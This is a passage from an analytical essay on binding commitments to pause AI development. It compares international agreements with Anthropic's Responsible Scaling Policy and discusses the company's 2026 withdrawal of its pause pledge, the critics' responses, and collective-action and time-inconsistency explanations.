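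Any power to respond to a breach should also last as long as the halt. The E3 had to act in the summer of 2025 or lose that power permanently, whatever the state of their negotiations. Both parties should have remedies, so that if one withdraws, the other is not left with obligations and no recourse. The remedies should range from mild to severe, because a state that can respond only by ending the agreement will tend to tolerate breaches, as the E3 did for years.

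The timetable for Iran would be too slow for AI. The agreement allowed up to 35 days for its dispute procedure, and the resolution allowed another 30. In Gan's example, a state has 5.7 months to respond two years into a halt, and these 65 days would take up more than a third of that time. Sanctions are also easier to restore than restraint in AI, because the Council could reapply its old resolutions unchanged but could not remove what a state had learned from a forbidden training run.

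The political settings differ too. Argentina could change its own law without a rival's consent, which made its promise easier to abandon. European governments share a court and a market and expect to bargain with one another indefinitely, so a country that escapes a fine still has reasons to cooperate. Iran faced several stronger states that had placed limits on it alone. The United States and China would each restrict their own AI development and police the other's, and neither could count on a court to settle a dispute.

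Argentina's experience also differs from a halt because dollar debts made the peg harder to abandon with each year that people trusted it. A halt that leaves chip purchases unrestricted would become more tempting to abandon as stocks of chips grew. The drafters cannot expect a halt to become harder to abandon merely because it lasts, and may need to make the deposit requirements or the limits on chips stricter over time.

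## A pause pledge that was withdrawn: Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

The rules that Argentina, the European Union and the Security Council adopted had the force of law, but the best-documented promise to pause AI development rested only on a company's own policy. Anthropic made the promise in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, without ever pausing because of it.

### What Anthropic promised

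The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched dangerous abilities in a model with the safeguards they required. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for instance, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and protections against theft of the model. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, reproduces the main sentence of the 2023 text, in which the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its models if its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures.

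Anthropic retained the promise in its October 2024 revision of the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic had measures to keep the risks acceptable.

By then the thresholds for stronger safeguards included models that could:

- substantially help a state with moderate resources to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
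- do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic
- dramatically speed up AI progress

Anthropic had to pause only if a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, and it never fully defined the safeguards above ASL-3.

The company ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the policy. Its chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to keep the company to its mission. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so it can withdraw a commitment without advance notice.

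Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, that there was also an exception for competitors from the start. In 2023 Anthropic reserved it for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 the company widened the exception so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

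| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Promise to pause, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Wider exception for competitors; full testing every six months instead of every three |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | No more commitment to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Fewer kinds of insider that ASL-3 security has to stop |
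| February 2026 | 3.0 | No general promise to pause |
| April to July 2026 | 3.1 to 3.4 | Two revisions of the threshold for automated AI research; more powers for the Trust |

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026. In it, the company promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever competitors did. It turned stronger measures, such as security against the most capable state-backed hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

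Anthropic also added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that are "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress on them. In a Risk Report, published every three to six months, the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is continuing. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other developers already impose, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers models above a very high threshold and leaves out important information.

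An appendix still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. In the appendix, "highly capable" means roughly able to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
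| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

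These terms reverse what happens in case of doubt. The old policy required Anthropic to stop if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate, whereas the new one lets it continue unless it has good evidence about other companies, which it acknowledges is hard to get. If Anthropic had four careful competitors with highly capable models, and an independent 80 percent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all four only 41 percent of the time, and otherwise the second promise would not apply. Neither promise to delay applies if one competitor is careless and close behind, the case that worries Anthropic most.

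Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, left the three promises unchanged. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had added that the company remained free to pause in other cases and "would strongly consider" doing so. This gave some indication of the company's intentions but created no new obligation.

### Why the company withdrew it

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the pledge was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

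In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped that governments would help with the most demanding safeguards by the time it needed them, but the US government had shown little interest in safety rules.

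Karnofsky, who led the rewrite after joining Anthropic in 2025, gave further reasons. He thought the policy worked when its goals were ambitious but achievable. For example, the ASL-3 requirements led many teams to work together to make the filters hard to evade. But he thought Anthropic might need to secure its models against the strongest state-backed attackers within about two years, and he saw no realistic way to do so without a pause or a comparable slowdown, which he did not think the company should undertake alone.

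He also argued that attaching a penalty to a finding distorted it. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could shut down development, staff had a strong reason to conclude that it had not. For example, suppose a company would lose 100 by pausing. If it failed to declare a dangerous model, it would lose 200 and society would lose 1,000. The company gains by declaring the model dangerous only if it thinks the chance of danger is above 50 percent, whereas society would want a pause at anything above 10 percent.

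The new policy deals with this by making the finding less damaging to the company. An alternative is to keep the pause but leave the finding to people who would not bear the losses from it. Anthropic did act cautiously when the consequences were manageable. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that its model had crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky's last argument was that nobody could write good conditions for a pause in advance, because whether stopping alone would help depends on the political situation and on what evidence would persuade others. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in some circumstances, but did not trust himself to specify them. Anthropic's later revisions give this some support. In July, after redefining its threshold for automated AI research for the second time in five months, Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult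 to operationalize".

### The critics' case

The critics mainly complain that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself. When someone objected that the 2023 policy was unclear about when the company would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, the image Volcker used for the Fed's money targets. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

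People may have made important decisions because of such statements. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about AI safety, and to argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the policy had played some part in recruitment, though he thought that talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disputed the point about regulation, since the company had hoped that lawmakers would copy its commitments. But he agreed that the 2023 text and many employees, himself included, had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified.

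Critics also argue that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the conditions whenever they become inconvenient. Habryka objects to Anthropic's continued use of the word "commitment", and Mowshowitz would replace it with "intention". Neither thinks Anthropic should have kept a bad policy merely because it had promised to. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but he wants people to hold the company responsible for having made the promise.

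Karnofsky replied that he had never expected such policies to produce a substantial voluntary pause. He had hoped they would improve safeguards and prepare the way for regulation. He also said he had seen little specific evidence of who had promised what or who had relied on those promises. Changing the policy was also difficult, since he had begun pressing for the new version in February 2025. He regretted, however, that the original had given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

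He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Economists would call this an argument for discretion, and under discretion the original promise would add little.

Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the change at first but became more positive. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and preferred an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the new reports, especially those on models used only inside the company. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release dangerously risky models, and that a pause would have alarmed the public in a way that a written admission of high risk would not. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without adding equivalent reports.

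Mowshowitz likewise welcomed the honesty, but concluded that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

The delay that the company announced in November 2026 is a partial test of discretion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic may extend it if security and alignment have not improved enough by January. Evidently the company can restrain itself without a rule. But the delay is only six weeks long, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected it to do the company much harm.

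### Time inconsistency, collective action or learning

Anthropic's explanation fits the earlier game between two states, except that more rivals make a simple promise to pause riskier. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but Anthropic has four rivals and gets 0 if it pauses while any of them continues. The promise is then worth making only if each rival has at least a 76 percent chance of following, compared with 33 percent when there is only one rival. Karnofsky believed that some companies close to the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity, so the true chance may have been far lower.

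The company's later conduct also supports this reading. In June, Anthropic warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers continued (*Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, Irish Times, 2026). In November, after the September calls for a slowdown, Amodei proposed legal limits that would bind Anthropic along with its competitors. A company that only wanted to be free of restraint would have less reason to ask for such laws, although asking carries little risk until a law is close to passing. Williams and Freund had complained in early 2026 that Anthropic was not pressing for regulation as hard as its own argument required.

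Anthropic also made some of the changes because of what it learned. It reported that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that testing every three months left too little time to improve the methods. These findings are mainly reasons to change the trigger for a pause or let outsiders apply it. Anthropic still needed the argument about competitors to justify no longer requiring a pause when the danger is clear.

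Time inconsistency is harder to establish, though the case somewhat resembles the patent example. By 2026 Anthropic had recruited staff and other developers had published similar policies, but the hardest part of the promise to keep was still to come. Anthropic had also relaxed some requirements as they came due. In May 2025, the month it put the ASL-3 security standard into effect, it narrowed the standard, saying that the insiders it excluded did not significantly affect the risk.

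The timing leaves it unclear whether Anthropic withdrew the promise because it might soon have had to pause. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could replace an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later it removed the promise. However, crossing that threshold would have required the company to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks, and to pause only if it could not. Staff had also been discussing a new version of the policy since January 2025. A company that wanted to exploit people's trust might have kept the promise until the last moment, as the unbound policymaker often does in Barro's model, but Anthropic announced the change before a pause was due.

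The available evidence therefore best supports the collective action explanation, with learning as a secondary cause. It does not rule out temptation, because Anthropic would probably have given the same public reasons if its main motive had been commercial. Only people inside the company know how much revenue and market share influenced the decision. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have paused if it had kept the promise and found its safeguards inadequate.

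### Who relied on the promise

According to Anthropic's post, the promise was meant to push the company's own staff to build safeguards, encourage competitors to adopt similar policies, and give governments a model for regulation. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published broadly similar frameworks, and by early 2026 eleven companies had followed Anthropic. Some also added filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union began requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

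This is real influence, though it is hard to say how much would have happened anyway. Neither Anthropic nor its critics name a competitor that slowed its training because of the promise. Competitors copied the form of the policy and some of its safeguards, which they could do without believing that Anthropic would ever stop training.

The people who did rely on the pause, mainly employees and others concerned about AI safety, could do little to punish Anthropic for removing it. In the inflation model, workers who stop trusting the government demand higher wages, which immediately hurts the government. People who stopped trusting Anthropic could resign, protest or disbelieve its next promise. Those responses may matter to a company that depends on idealistic researchers, but they did not stop Anthropic from recruiting or raising money.

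### Whether an escape clause would have helped

Anthropic's pause pledge had an escape clause from the start, so the lack of one cannot explain the loss of trust. The company put the clause in a footnote, and many people who discussed the policy treated the pause as binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

The 2024 exception was also narrower than the freedom Anthropic gave itself in 2026. It applied only if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to be the first to do so. To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to identify such a developer, admit that its own models added to the danger and campaign for regulation. By rewriting the policy, it avoided having to show that the condition had been met.

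With a prominent exception, Anthropic would probably have lost less trust later, because people would have known that the promise depended on competitors, and using the exception would have followed the policy. But Anthropic would also have gained less trust in 2023, because recruits and critics would have been less impressed by a pause that any careless competitor could cancel. Karnofsky's own suggested wording from 2024 would have had this effect. No comparable company has displayed its exception openly and then used it, so nobody can measure the difference.

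Anthropic could instead have kept the old policy and invoked the exception when necessary. Karnofsky leaned against this but said it would not obviously have been wrong. Williams and Freund worried that it would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. That danger exists only while the company itself decides whether the exception applies. An outside panel could have confirmed what the competitor had done, much as the panel in the sample pause clause confirms a breach.

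In the new roadmap, Anthropic takes the opposite approach by promising less and trying to deliver it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its filters, nearly three months early. This supports Karnofsky's claim that achievable goals can motivate a company. But better filters also make Anthropic's products safer to sell, so meeting that goal is weak evidence of whether the company would make a large commercial sacrifice.

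### When the promiser is a state

Unlike Anthropic, a state can require all the developers in its territory to pause together, so that a careful company does not lose ground to a careless domestic rival. The collective action problem remains between states, but it involves fewer parties, and they can negotiate inspections and penalties. Anthropic had to guess from outside what its competitors were doing, and antitrust law limits how far companies can agree to hold back.

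States can also give a rival control over changes to a commitment. Anthropic's board could remove the pause pledge on the day it published the new text. A government that controls the legislature can repeal a domestic law almost as freely, but a treaty can require the rival's consent to any amendment and several months' notice before withdrawal.

The rival would also stop its own development in reliance on the promise, which no competitor did with Anthropic's. It could resume if the other side did, so a state would lose more than a company by withdrawing, provided that the rival finds out in time. A state would also be more tempted to withdraw, since it might hope for a decisive military lead, and it has no higher government that it can ask to bind everyone.

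The argument against pausing alone is also different for a state than for a company. Karnofsky expected a company that paused alone to look deluded and to energise its competitors. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. A national pause would slow the competition China faces, which one company's pause would hardly do.

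Lifland's proposal also specifies in advance when the pause could end, so a restart after failed talks would follow the announced plan instead of breaking a promise. But the United States alone would decide whether the talks had failed, and China would have to judge whether that decision was honest.
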